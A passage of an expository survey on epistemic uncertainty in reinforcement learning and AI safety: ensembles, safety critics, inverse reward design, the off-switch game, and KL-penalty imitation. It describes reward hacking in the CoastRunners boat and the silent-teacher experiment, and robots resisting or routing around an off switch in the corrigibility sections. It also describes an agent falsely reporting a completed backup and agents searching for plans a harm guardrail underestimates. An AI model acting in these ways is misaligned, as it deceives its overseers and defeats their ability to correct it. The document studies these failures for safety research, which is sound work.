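An agent should recognise its uncertainty before it reaches a dangerous state. In Q-learning, uncertainty can propagate back to earlier states as errors do, but only if the agent keeps a separate value estimate for each hypothesis.

Suppose an earlier action leads, without any reward, to a state where B is the only action available. If each network learns from its own estimate of B, with a discount factor of 0.9, the five estimates for the earlier action are 10.8, 8.1, −9, 9.9 and 7.2, with a standard deviation of 7.3. If every network instead learns from the average estimate of B, all five estimates are 5.4, and the disagreement disappears although the agent has learned nothing new. Osband and colleagues prove that a common way of fitting uncertain value estimates has this flaw. Bootstrapped DQN avoids it by training each head on its own predictions.

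van der Vaart, Spaan and Yorke-Smith (2025), in *Epistemic Bellman Operators*, study the process in general. They treat the agent's beliefs about values as a distribution and update it by the rule

Q ← r + γQ′ + ε

where Q′ is a draw from the current beliefs about the next state, and ε is the extra uncertainty that comes from limited data about this step. They prove that repeating the update always leads to the same final distribution, whatever the starting beliefs. In the simplest case, with a single state that leads back to itself, the final variance is

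Var(Q) = Var(ε)/(1 − γ²)

With γ = 0.9, this is about 5 times the variance of a single step, and with γ = 0.99 it is about 50 times, so small uncertainties about each step can add up to a large uncertainty about the long run. The proof shows that the estimate converges, but whether it converges to the right amount of uncertainty depends on ε, which must come from outside the method.

### How the methods compare

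| Method | What it stores | How it estimates epistemic uncertainty | Cost per decision | Separates the two uncertainties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Several networks, or several heads on one | Spread of the estimates | One pass per network; less with shared layers | Partly, if each network also predicts a variance |
| Dropout | One network | Spread over repeated random passes | Several passes | Partly, but the spread need not shrink with more data |
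| Randomised priors | An ensemble plus fixed random networks | Spread of the sums | As for an ensemble, plus the priors | Better than a plain ensemble in states without data |
| Epinet | One large network and a small one | Changes in output as z varies | One large pass and several small ones | Yes, through joint predictions |
| Evidential network | One network with extra outputs | A formula based on the evidence | One pass | Yes, if the evidence is accurate |
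| Deep kernel learning | One network and a set of reference points | Distance from the reference points | One pass | No |

Charpentier and colleagues compared four of these methods by adding them to DQN agents on three simple control tasks: balancing a pole, swinging up a jointed arm and landing a spacecraft. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as an agent gains experience in training, but only PostNet's did. When the researchers replaced the agents' observations with random noise, PostNet and deep kernel learning reliably produced high uncertainty estimates, but dropout and ensembles did not.

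They then added noise to the observations, actions or physics of the tasks. Uncertainty estimates from PostNet and deep kernel learning generally rose when the observations were noisy. Noisy actions were the hardest case, and none of the methods has a guarantee for them. Agents also received more reward when they sampled from their epistemic uncertainty, as in Thompson sampling, than from their aleatoric uncertainty.

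These results favour methods that measure distance from the training data, but pure noise is easy to recognise as unfamiliar. Charpentier had also helped develop PostNet, and the comparison used ordinary ensembles, apparently without randomised priors.

### Ensembles in lava and CoinRun

Spotting an unfamiliar state is useful only if it helps an agent avoid harm. To test whether it does, Kenton and colleagues trained nine DQN agents on their lava grids, each with different random initial weights, and averaged their value estimates. They also tried a majority vote among the nine, a single agent trained with dropout, and a blocker that learned during training which moves led into lava. When the blocker rejected the agent's best move, the agent tried the next best, and if the blocker rejected every move, the episode ended. In the harder version of the task, the agent could see only the squares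 around it and had to uncover the map as it moved.

Most of these methods led to fewer catastrophes on new grids than a single DQN agent, even after training on very few grids. In one example, one of the nine networks would have stepped into the lava, but the average of all nine kept the agent away from it. The blocker also reduced catastrophes, but with more than 100 training grids it solved fewer new grids than the single agent, possibly because it rejected too many harmless moves. None of the methods produced an agent that could solve every new grid.

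The researchers then used a version of CoinRun with lava as the only hazard. They trained five agents on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels and combined them by majority vote or by averaging their outputs. Combining agents did not significantly reduce catastrophes in this game, though it helped slightly with only ten training levels. An agent with dropout did worse than an ordinary agent.

The ensemble's disagreement nevertheless helped to predict catastrophes. Kenton and colleagues calculated a warning score,

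U = αμ + βσ

where μ is the mean of the five agents' value estimates for the current state, σ is their standard deviation, and α and β are weights. On 1,000 new levels, agents trained on ten levels predicted a catastrophe one step ahead better if the score included σ. Including σ helped less for catastrophes within ten steps, and less for agents trained on more levels.

One proposed use of the score is to call for human help. But in CoinRun, an agent one step from the lava is usually already in the air, and a human could not save it either. A warning at that point would be more useful for a slow-moving robot, which can still stop.

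### LEEP

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* introduces LEEP, a training method that uses an ensemble to approximate the epistemic POMDP, in which the agent does not know which of several plausible worlds it is in. Ghosh and colleagues train four policies, each on its own random sample of the training levels. They combine the policies by taking the highest probability that any of them assigns to each action, then rescaling these probabilities to sum to 1.

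Suppose there are two actions, left and right. In a familiar state, all four policies give left a probability of 0.95, and so does the combined policy. In an unfamiliar state, three policies give left 0.9 and the fourth gives right 0.9. The highest probability for each action is then 0.9, so the combined policy chooses between them at random. This adds randomness only where the policies disagree, which an ordinary entropy bonus cannot do.

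During training, each policy also pays a penalty for differing from the combined policy:

loss = ordinary loss + α KL(πᵢ ‖ π)

The KL divergence measures how far policy i is from the combined policy π. Without this penalty, each policy could specialise in its own sample and be hard to combine with the rest. The researchers set α to 1.

LEEP was trained on 200 levels of each of four games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates levels automatically, and then tested on new levels. It scored higher than PPO (a standard policy-gradient method) with an entropy bonus on Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. On BigFish the two scored about the same, but LEEP's results varied less between runs. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell during training until it was below that of the untrained random policy, but LEEP's did not.

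In further tests on Maze and Heist, an ensemble without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, and averaging the policies' probabilities worked less well than taking the highest. A run of 50 million steps took about five hours on four graphics processors, and a larger ensemble would have been much slower because the processors lacked the memory for it. The researchers acknowledge that four policies only crudely approximate everything an agent might believe.

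LEEP makes an agent hedge, but its final policy cannot raise an alarm or remember failed attempts. Because it uses the highest probability that any of the four policies assigns to each action, one mistaken policy can keep a harmful action in consideration even when the other three reject it. This rule is reasonable in a maze, where a wrong turn only wastes time, but it would be unsuitable in an environment with lava.

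### Pessimism when learning from fixed data

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from existing records, such as those of past medical treatments, so it cannot correct an overestimate by trying the action. Suppose ten actions are missing from the data, all with a true value of 0, and the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.5 on average, and a greedy agent will choose that action because of the error.

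The usual remedy is pessimism. As Smit (2021), in *Know what it does not know*, explains, the agent should choose the action with the highest lower bound, not the highest estimate. One such bound is

mean − kσ

where k sets the degree of caution. An algorithm called SAC-N takes the lowest estimate from an ensemble of N networks instead. With normally distributed estimates, the lowest of five is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of ten 1.5, and the lowest of a hundred 2.5. Adding networks therefore makes the agent more cautious, even if it is no less certain than before.

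*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generalises SAC-N by building a set of plausible values for all the actions in a state and optimising for the worst case in that set. *SHAPO* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that are still exploring, by basing each policy update on pessimistic assumptions about what the agent does not know.

Pessimism keeps an agent from relying on estimates that have little support, but it cannot distinguish a dangerous unknown action from a good one. This is often an acceptable tradeoff for an agent with fixed data. An agent that can gather more data would also miss chances to learn.

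### Safety critics

Many recent systems estimate danger separately from reward. They train a separate network, called a safety critic, to predict the chance or severity of a future accident. The agent can then reject an action whose predicted risk is too high.

*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) describes a safety critic for robots built from an evidential network. A robot carries out its chosen action only if the predicted risk and the epistemic uncertainty are both below set limits. Otherwise, a recovery policy learned from human demonstrations moves the robot to a safer position. Shithil and Liu tested the system on two simulated tasks and on a real robot arm that had to plug in a USB connector without touching nearby parts or pressing too hard.

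The next table compares the full system with a version that considered only the predicted risk. The counts of unsafe events cover all of training.

| Task | Unsafe events, risk only | Unsafe events, risk and uncertainty | Success, risk only | Success, risk and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a block from a stack | 234 | 154 | 77 per cent | 81 per cent |
| Placing a nut on a peg | 360 | 310 | 63 per cent | 67 per cent |
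| Plugging in a USB connector | 32 | 15 | 66 per cent | 83 per cent |

Uncertainty was not a good substitute for predicted risk, because a version that intervened only when uncertainty was high had more unsafe events overall than the version that used only risk. This fits the earlier point that most unfamiliar things are harmless. The full system also needed examples of failure in order to set its limits. Shithil and Liu do not claim that it can prevent every accident.

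On the USB task, the evidential critic took 2.6 milliseconds per decision, compared with 4.2 for dropout and 8.2 for an ensemble. The robot chose an action only every 100 milliseconds, so all three methods were fast enough. An ensemble would be harder to use in a system that has to act faster or has much larger networks.

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest cost estimate from an ensemble, so a single low estimate is not enough to approve a dangerous action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026), the critic's uncertainty can control how strongly a filter corrects the agent's actions. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) does something similar for self-driving cars. It measures epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement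 between critics and aleatoric uncertainty by the variance of the predicted returns.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply the same caution to models of how the world works. They sample several models that fit the data and require the agent's behaviour to be safe in all of them. They prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, the agent will very probably stay safe throughout training.

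### The price of caution

A safety critic that overestimates danger can stop an agent from completing its task. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) deliberately trains its critic to overestimate, by raising the predicted risk of actions that the current policy would take and lowering it for actions in the recorded data. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe But Not Sorry* that this can make the predicted risk high almost everywhere, so that the agent has no signal for which direction is safer and stops improving.

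Their alternative concentrates the pessimism where the critic is uncertain. They measure how strongly a state and action could change the critic's parameters and call the result u. They weight the pessimism by log(1 + u) and double that weight if the predicted cost is above average. A well-understood, low-cost action with u = 0.1 gets a weight of about 0.1, while a poorly understood, high-cost one with u = 10 gets 4.8. In one navigation task, the error in the direction of the predicted cost was 0.10 with this method, compared with 0.58 for an ordinary safety critic and 1.95 for a conservative one.

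The table shows average results per episode for two of the six tasks. In CarButton2, a simulated car has to reach buttons while avoiding hazards, and in HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit.

| Agent | CarButton2 reward | CarButton2 cost | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety critic | 7.51 | 10.30 | 5.71 | 21.82 |
| Ordinary safety critic | 2.48 | 4.04 | 3.19 | 0.32 |
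| Conservative safety critic | 6.45 | 6.49 | 4.13 | 2.71 |
| Uncertainty-weighted safety critic | 7.69 | 6.32 | 3.76 | 0.20 |

In CarButton2, the ordinary critic had the lowest cost but lost two thirds of the reward. The uncertainty-weighted critic kept all of the reward and cut the cost by 39 per cent compared with no critic, but its cost of 6.32 was still above 5, which appears to be the limit for that task. In HalfCheetah, the uncertainty-weighted critic was the safest of the four but earned a third less reward than the agent with no critic. Weighting by uncertainty improved the trade-off between safety and performance but did not remove it, and results varied widely between episodes.

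### When every network makes the same mistake

Disagreement between networks can reveal only the errors that differ between them. Suppose each network's error has a shared part with a standard deviation of 3 and an individual part with a standard deviation of 1. The networks' estimates then have a spread of about 1, but the typical error of their average is √(3² + 1²/5), or about 3.03, with five networks and still about 3.00 with a hundred. Adding networks makes the measurement of the individual errors more precise without helping to detect the shared error.

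Networks in an ensemble can share an error because they fill gaps in the data in the same way, as when an ensemble that has never received a reward predicts zero everywhere. They can also share an error because they are all too simple for the task. If every network can represent only a straight line and the true values form a V, they will all learn nearly the same wrong line, even with unlimited data. *Selective Dyna-style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (2020) compares ensembles and randomised priors with a learned variance, an extra output that reflects the size of the model's errors. This output could reveal the poor fit in the V example because the errors are visible in the training data.

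Misleading data can also lead the members of an ensemble to agree on a mistake. The CoinRun agents learned to head right instead of looking for the coin, and an ensemble of them might agree on that shortcut because nothing in training contradicts it.

The USB experiment shows how much a change in conditions can weaken an ensemble. After training their safety critics, Shithil and Liu added distracting objects and rearranged the cables. The share of unsafe runs that the ensemble detected fell from 82 to 43 per cent, and the evidential critic's share fell from 82 to 57 per cent. The ensemble also flagged fewer safe runs. One would expect both changes in the ensemble if its networks wrongly agreed that the new scenes were safe, but the researchers don't report how much the networks disagreed on the unsafe runs they missed.

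Developers try to prevent shared errors by making the networks differ. The simplest way is to start them from different random parameters, but Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues warn in *Echoes of Socratic Doubt* (2024) that this does not guarantee diversity. Giving the networks different data may also add little. Osband and colleagues found that, on Atari games, bootstrapped DQN performed about as well when every head learned from all the data as when the heads learned from different data. They suggest that small initial differences grew because each head learned from its own predictions. They also note that sharing layers makes the heads less diverse, and that random starting points will not be enough for every problem.

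The evidence for randomised priors is stronger, since agents succeeded on the large grids with them and failed without them. But Osband and colleagues saw little or no benefit from a different design, which pulled each network's parameters towards random starting values instead of adding a fixed network to its output. Larger ensembles helped, but the gains soon levelled off.

Priors make the networks disagree only where data are scarce, because training cancels the priors' effect everywhere else. Disagreement can therefore show where an agent lacks experience, but not where its experience consistently supports a false belief. If a flawed reward favours a harmful action, the networks may agree that the action is valuable, but their agreement is not evidence that it is safe.

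## When the reward itself favours the harmful action

An agent can notice that a rewarded action is harmful only if it is uncertain about what its designers meant the reward to convey. In simple settings, agents with this uncertainty avoid hazards that nobody planned for and accept correction from people. But they lose that caution as they become certain, and they can become certain of something false if none of their hypotheses is true.

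### A boat that went in circles

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, its average score was 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

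An ensemble would not have helped, because its networks would all have correctly predicted a high return from another lap. A safety critic might have stopped the boat, but only if someone had already decided to count fires and crashes as harm.

Uncertainty about the intended reward could have changed the agent's choice. Suppose the designers wanted either points or a finished race. Finishing the race is worth 100 in both cases, while circling is worth 120 if they wanted points and nothing if they wanted a finished race. If the agent assigns probability p to the designers wanting points, circling has an expected value of 120p, so the agent should finish the race unless p is above about 0.83. It is difficult to get a sensible value for p.

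### Treating the reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to calculate such probabilities. In its example, an engineer builds a robot to reach a target quickly along dirt paths, avoiding grass. The engineer never considers lava, so the reward gives no reliable guidance about it, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive through it.

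Their method treats the reward Alice wrote as evidence about the reward she intended. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they have in mind:

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(βV)

V is how much intended reward a robot would collect on the training maps if it followed the written reward. The number β reflects how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over intended rewards.

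Suppose the robot thinks Alice is equally likely to be indifferent to lava or to value each crossing at −10 points. She has written a reward with no lava penalty. If her training maps contained no lava, a penalty would not have changed the robot's behaviour there, so its absence is no evidence of her wishes, and the two possibilities remain equally likely.

Now suppose the maps did contain lava, and crossing it saved 1 point of travel. With β = 1, an Alice who disliked lava would leave out the penalty about 1 time in 8,000, while an Alice who didn't mind it would leave it out 73 per cent of the time. The probability that she dislikes lava falls to about 1 in 6,000. The robot should therefore draw different conclusions from the same reward depending on where the designer expected to use it.

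The robot also has to account for the uncertainty when it plans. Suppose lava might be worth −10, 0 or +10 points, with equal probability. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward drives through the lava to save 1 point of travel. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of rewards from the posterior and plan for the worst one. In this example, the shortcut is worth −9 in the worst case, so the robot goes round. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes such planners as aiming to choose actions whose reward varies little across the posterior.

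Worst-case planning needs a reference point, because rewards have no natural zero. If the designers give standing still a value of zero under every hypothesis, the robot moves only when moving is better than standing still under all of them. In an initial comparison of several reference points, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results with the robot's average behaviour in training. When uncertain, their robot therefore favours routes like those it would have taken in training.

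They tested the method on grids where 5 per cent of the squares were lava, although the training maps had none. In the harder version, the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each square. It still drove into lava less often than a robot that took the reward literally. Both robots did worse when a program first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, partly because the program sometimes labelled lava as a target. In another test, lava matched a target on one sensor and grass on the other, and the robot headed for a square that matched a target on both.

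The researchers acknowledge that this caution applies to good surprises too, so their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold. The method also needs a set of possible rewards that includes a reasonable approximation to the true one. If the robot perceived terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no simple weighting of those colours would match what Alice wanted.

Inverse reward design might not have stopped the boat in CoastRunners either. It assumes that the written reward works well in the environment the designer had in mind, but the score failed in the game OpenAI chose it for. The method would therefore treat the circling as evidence that OpenAI wanted the boat to circle, unless someone specified that the designers had not foreseen the lagoon.

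### The off-switch game

Someone who sees a boat on fire can switch the agent off, but the agent may have a reason to prevent this, because it usually can't achieve its objective, whatever that is, while switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how uncertainty about the objective can give a robot a reason to leave the switch alone.

In their game, the robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it does not know U, the value to her of the action it is considering. It can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

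Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the human knows U, she allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot gains 4 points by waiting because she prevents a loss of 10 points in 40 per cent of cases.

Waiting can be better than both acting and switching off only if the human's decision carries information about U. A lightning strike that was as likely to switch the robot off before a good action as before a bad one would provide no such information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than either alternative, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

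The gain from waiting disappears when the robot is certain, and it can become a loss when the human makes mistakes. If p is the robot's probability that the action is good and e is the probability that the human decides wrongly, waiting is worth 10p − 10e and acting is worth 20p − 10.

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, human never errs | Wait, human errs 20 per cent of the time | Waiting is better if the human errs less than |
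|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 40 per cent of the time |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 10 per cent of the time |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 1 per cent of the time |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 8 | Never better |

In this example, the robot should wait only if the human is less likely than the robot to be wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when human rationality is limited, a robot must have some uncertainty to leave its off switch alone. Ignoring the human can be the right choice. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should not let the toddler turn it off.

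Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive the gain from waiting when the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

gain = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and her decisions depend strongly on U. The second is the expected loss from letting her overrule the robot if her decisions had nothing to do with U. If U has a mean of 2 and the human never errs, the gain is about 0.01 points when U has a standard deviation of 1, and 3.07 when it has a standard deviation of 10.

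Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. If an action is good with probability 0.99 and the human errs 5 per cent of the time, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting for the human's decision is worth 9.4. A robot that wrongly puts the probability at 0.6 will wait and lose 0.4 points on average. In the researchers' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

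### When the agent stops deferring

These results assume that the robot reasons correctly from sound beliefs about human values. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if a programmer makes a mistake. In one of the paper's games, a safe action is worth 1 point to the human, while a risky one is worth either 2 or −50 points, depending on a condition that only the human knows. Both cases are equally likely, and the human can advise the robot. But the robot's reward formula has a 10 per cent chance of containing a sign error that turns the −50 into +54.

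A robot with the faulty formula always takes the risky action, because that action scores higher under the formula in both cases. The human therefore loses 50 points in 5 per cent of games, or 2.5 points per game on average, which is more than she can win in the rest. The robot is uncertain about the condition but not about the formula. An off switch therefore doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the robot will use the same formula and carry on.

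Making the robot automatically obey the switch raises the human's expected score to 0.9. In another version of the game, however, the robot can take a route on which the human cannot press the switch, and with the faulty formula it takes that route.

Critics have raised a more general objection, the problem of fully updated deference, which doesn't depend on a programming error. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a challenge from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley. In its example, an AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is uncertain only about which colour that is.

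Suppose this AI considers only two hypotheses, that people want blue paperclips or that they want red ones, and expects them to pick the colour they want 80 per cent of the time. In reality, people don't want a universe full of paperclips, but they slightly prefer blue and pick it in 60 of 100 choices. Starting from even odds, the AI now favours "blue" by about a trillion to one. By its own calculation, it has almost no epistemic uncertainty left and almost nothing to gain from asking. If people try to switch it off, it will attribute that to human error.

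An agent that expects to learn more later may also resist shutdown while it is still uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. In the game with 60:40 odds, waiting for a human who errs 5 per cent of the time is worth 5.5 points, but disabling the switch and learning U another way is worth 6. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on the agent's sources of information as well as its calibration.

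One reply is that an agent with the right hypothesis among its candidates stops deferring only once it has learned what people want, and obeying their mistakes would then make them worse off. This is a good answer for such an agent, but the paperclip example shows what can happen when the right hypothesis is missing.

Another reply is that the agent should check whether even its best hypothesis fits the data. The "blue" hypothesis predicts about 80 blue choices in 100, and 60 is five standard deviations below that. An agent that ran this check would know that something was wrong, even though its posterior put almost all the probability on "blue". Carey discusses a scheme in which the robot first follows human suggestions for a fixed period, then checks how well its model predicts them. Carey warns that protecting an agent against some kinds of modelling error leaves it exposed to the others.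 For example, if people had picked blue 80 times, the agent would have found nothing wrong.

Some researchers would rather not rely on uncertainty at all. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to construct goals so that an agent accepts changes to them at any time, although the agent may do serious damage before anyone asks for a change. *The Veto Variable* discusses a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for agents that have no preference between running for a shorter or a longer time.

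### Why imitating trusted people can fail

Developers can also limit the damage from a flawed reward by keeping the agent close to behaviour that people already trust. Many developers of language models do this with a KL penalty, which lowers a model's reward as it departs further from a base model that learned to predict human text. If the base model gives an action a probability of 1 in 1,000, the penalty for always taking that action is 6.9 nats. If the base model gives it zero probability, the penalty is infinite.

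Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) explain in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* why penalising an agent for departing from a base model can fail. Suppose trusted people would never take a certain action, but the base model has limited data and gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that copies the base model exactly receives no penalty, yet it sometimes takes that action.

A stronger agent could search for such openings. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every hypothesis about human behaviour that a computer program can express and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Each hypothesis that fits the data has a variant in which people behave the same way until some unprecedented event, then do whatever maximises the agent's reward. Since the event has never happened, the data fit the variant equally well.

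If the variant takes 20 extra bits to write, it has about a millionth of the original's weight. Once the event occurs, the agent can start maximising its reward with a total KL divergence of no more than 20 × ln 2, or about 14 nats, however long it continues. Cohen and colleagues prove that simple unprecedented events become rarer extremely slowly as the training data grow, so more data makes little difference. They point out that self-driving cars still meet new road conditions despite their enormous training sets.

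The imitator's uncertainty is reasonable here because it can't rule out the variant. But the KL penalty lets the agent choose any behaviour the imitator hasn't ruled out, if the reward outweighs the penalty.

### An experiment with a silent teacher

To see whether something similar happens in practice, the researchers trained an agent to play a teacher in written conversations. The language model Mixtral wrote the student's replies and was also the base model for the KL penalty. Another program scored how positive each reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

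The agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies. The first few silences used much of this budget. After those, the base model gave further silence a high probability, so staying silent used little more of the budget.

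A budget of 10 nats is enough to make an agent always do something the base model would do once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think real teachers would behave like this even more rarely. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the base model's teaching better in 84.7 per cent of comparisons with the 10-nat agent and 88.7 per cent of those with the 20-nat agent. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agent was silent about as often and the 20-nat agent more often, although average divergence per token was lower. The researchers conclude that developers should track total divergence.

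The experiment supports only part of the theory. Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator, and silence was bad teaching but not catastrophic. The experiment also did not confirm that policies which nearly maximise reward tend to be simple.

### From "wouldn't" to "mightn't"

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). The pessimistic imitator considers only the hypotheses about what a trusted person would do that have enough posterior weight, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a human for help with the remaining probability. The table shows an example with three equally likely hypotheses.

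| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | – |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | – |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | – |
| Ordinary imitator (average) | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Pessimistic imitator (lowest) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 |

With the ordinary imitator, an agent can always choose action C for a KL penalty of 3 nats. With the pessimistic one, the penalty is infinite, because under hypothesis 1 the person would never take that action. LEEP's rule of taking the highest probability would instead keep C available. If one of the three hypotheses is true, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would, so the KL penalty is at least as strict as one measured from the person's actual behaviour.

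The researchers describe this as a change from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do". With an ordinary imitator, the agent has to avoid only what the imitator predicts the person would certainly never do, while a pessimistic imitator also makes it avoid anything that, based on the imitator's predictions, the person might never do.

The pessimistic imitator asks for help less often as it learns. However, calculating its probabilities exactly is not feasible, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test. They suggest an ensemble might be a step towards one, but are reluctant to rely on it where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers every important hypothesis. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could keep an agent from doing some things better than humans.

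### Estimating harm with a separate predictor

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a separate system for judging whether an agent's actions are harmful. Their "Scientist AI" would answer questions about the world without pursuing goals in it. It would consider many theories, weight each one by its simplicity and its fit to the data, and average their predictions. Developers could use it as a guardrail that blocks an action if the probability of harm is too high.

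The averaging also covers different interpretations of a safety rule. Suppose an agent plans to delete old records, and the rule forbids "harm to customers". On the most natural reading, which has a probability of 0.9, deletion has a 1 per cent chance of causing harm. On a broader reading that includes the loss of a customer's history, which has a probability of 0.1, the chance is 60 per cent. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 60 = 6.9 per cent, so a guardrail with a 5 per cent limit would block the deletion. A system that used only the more likely reading would allow it. Bengio and colleagues also suggest a stricter option, which blocks an action if it seems harmful on even one reasonable reading.

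*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) sets out a more formal guardrail, which withholds an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold α compared with withholding it. If the risk of harm is 1 per cent without the answer and 6.9 per cent with it, the log-odds rise by 2.0, so a threshold of 1 would block the answer. Doing nothing can also be dangerous, as when a car stops on a motorway, so a guardrail for an agent needs a cautious default action as well as the ability to refuse.

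Some theories might predict the data well but contain hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues argue that these would have little influence, since even 10 extra bits of instructions would reduce a theory's prior weight by a factor of 1,024. Cohen and colleagues use similar arithmetic but conclude that an agent that searches for an unlikely hypothesis may be able to exploit it. An unlikely theory barely affects an average, but a capable agent might search through many plans until it finds one whose danger the guardrail underestimates. Bengio and colleagues want the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, to make such plans harder to find.

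The full system is still a research plan. Bengio and colleagues point out that existing methods for sampling theories from a posterior have worked only with short theories in narrow fields. In the meantime, they suggest adapting existing language models as guardrails, though these are less reliable.

### When feedback can't separate two goals

Even an agent that considers the right hypothesis may never receive evidence for it. Suppose an agent's job is to back up files, and a reviewer rates its work after seeing only its final message. One hypothesis is that the reviewer wants the files backed up, and another is that she wants a message saying so. Both predict a high rating whenever the message reports success, so if the agent starts with odds of nine to one in favour of the first hypothesis, a million such ratings will not change them.

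Reinforcement learning has this problem in a general form. The hypothesis that the goal is simply to receive reward fits every reward the agent has received, and no future reward can contradict it. If the agent later finds a way to control its own reward, this hypothesis gives it a reason to do so.

An agent that keeps both hypotheses can at least plan cautiously by looking for actions that are acceptable under either one. In the backup example, it would make the backup and report it truthfully, whereas an agent with a single hypothesis might learn to send only the message. The reviewer could also provide better evidence by opening the backup folder, because her first low rating for a false report would distinguish the two hypotheses.

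Bengio and colleagues suggest a related approach to text. Their system would treat a document as evidence that someone wrote a claim, not that the claim is true, and would consider the writer's motives as another possible explanation for the claim. An agent could similarly treat a high rating as evidence that the reviewer approved, without assuming the result was good. The agent would still need evidence other than the ratings to find out whether the result was good.

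## Irreversible actions and the limits of trial and error

An agent that destroys itself cannot learn from the mistake, so any doubt it has about such an action must come from prior knowledge, experience of similar situations, or someone else. An agent that tries to learn everything by trial will eventually either destroy itself or lose the ability to destroy itself. An agent that can ask for help may do better, but the proofs of this rely on strong assumptions.

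### Two worlds that look the same

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example of a trap. In one world, action *a* earns a reward of 1 every time, while action *b* leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever, whatever the agent does. In another world, the two actions are swapped. The agent cannot tell which world it is in before its first move. If it always starts with *a*, it does perfectly in the first world but is trapped in the second. If it flips a coin to choose, it has an even chance of being trapped in each world.

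Theorists measure such losses as regret, which is the best policy's expected reward minus the agent's. An agent is said to have learned its world if its average regret per step approaches zero as the time horizon grows. No algorithm can achieve this in both of Kosoy's worlds.

Most theory avoids the problem of irreversible actions by assumption. Some researchers assume that the agent can always return to any state it has left, and others reset it to the start after each episode. A less obvious way is to compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its current state. An agent in a trap then scores perfectly, because no policy could do better there.

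### How an ideal agent represents death

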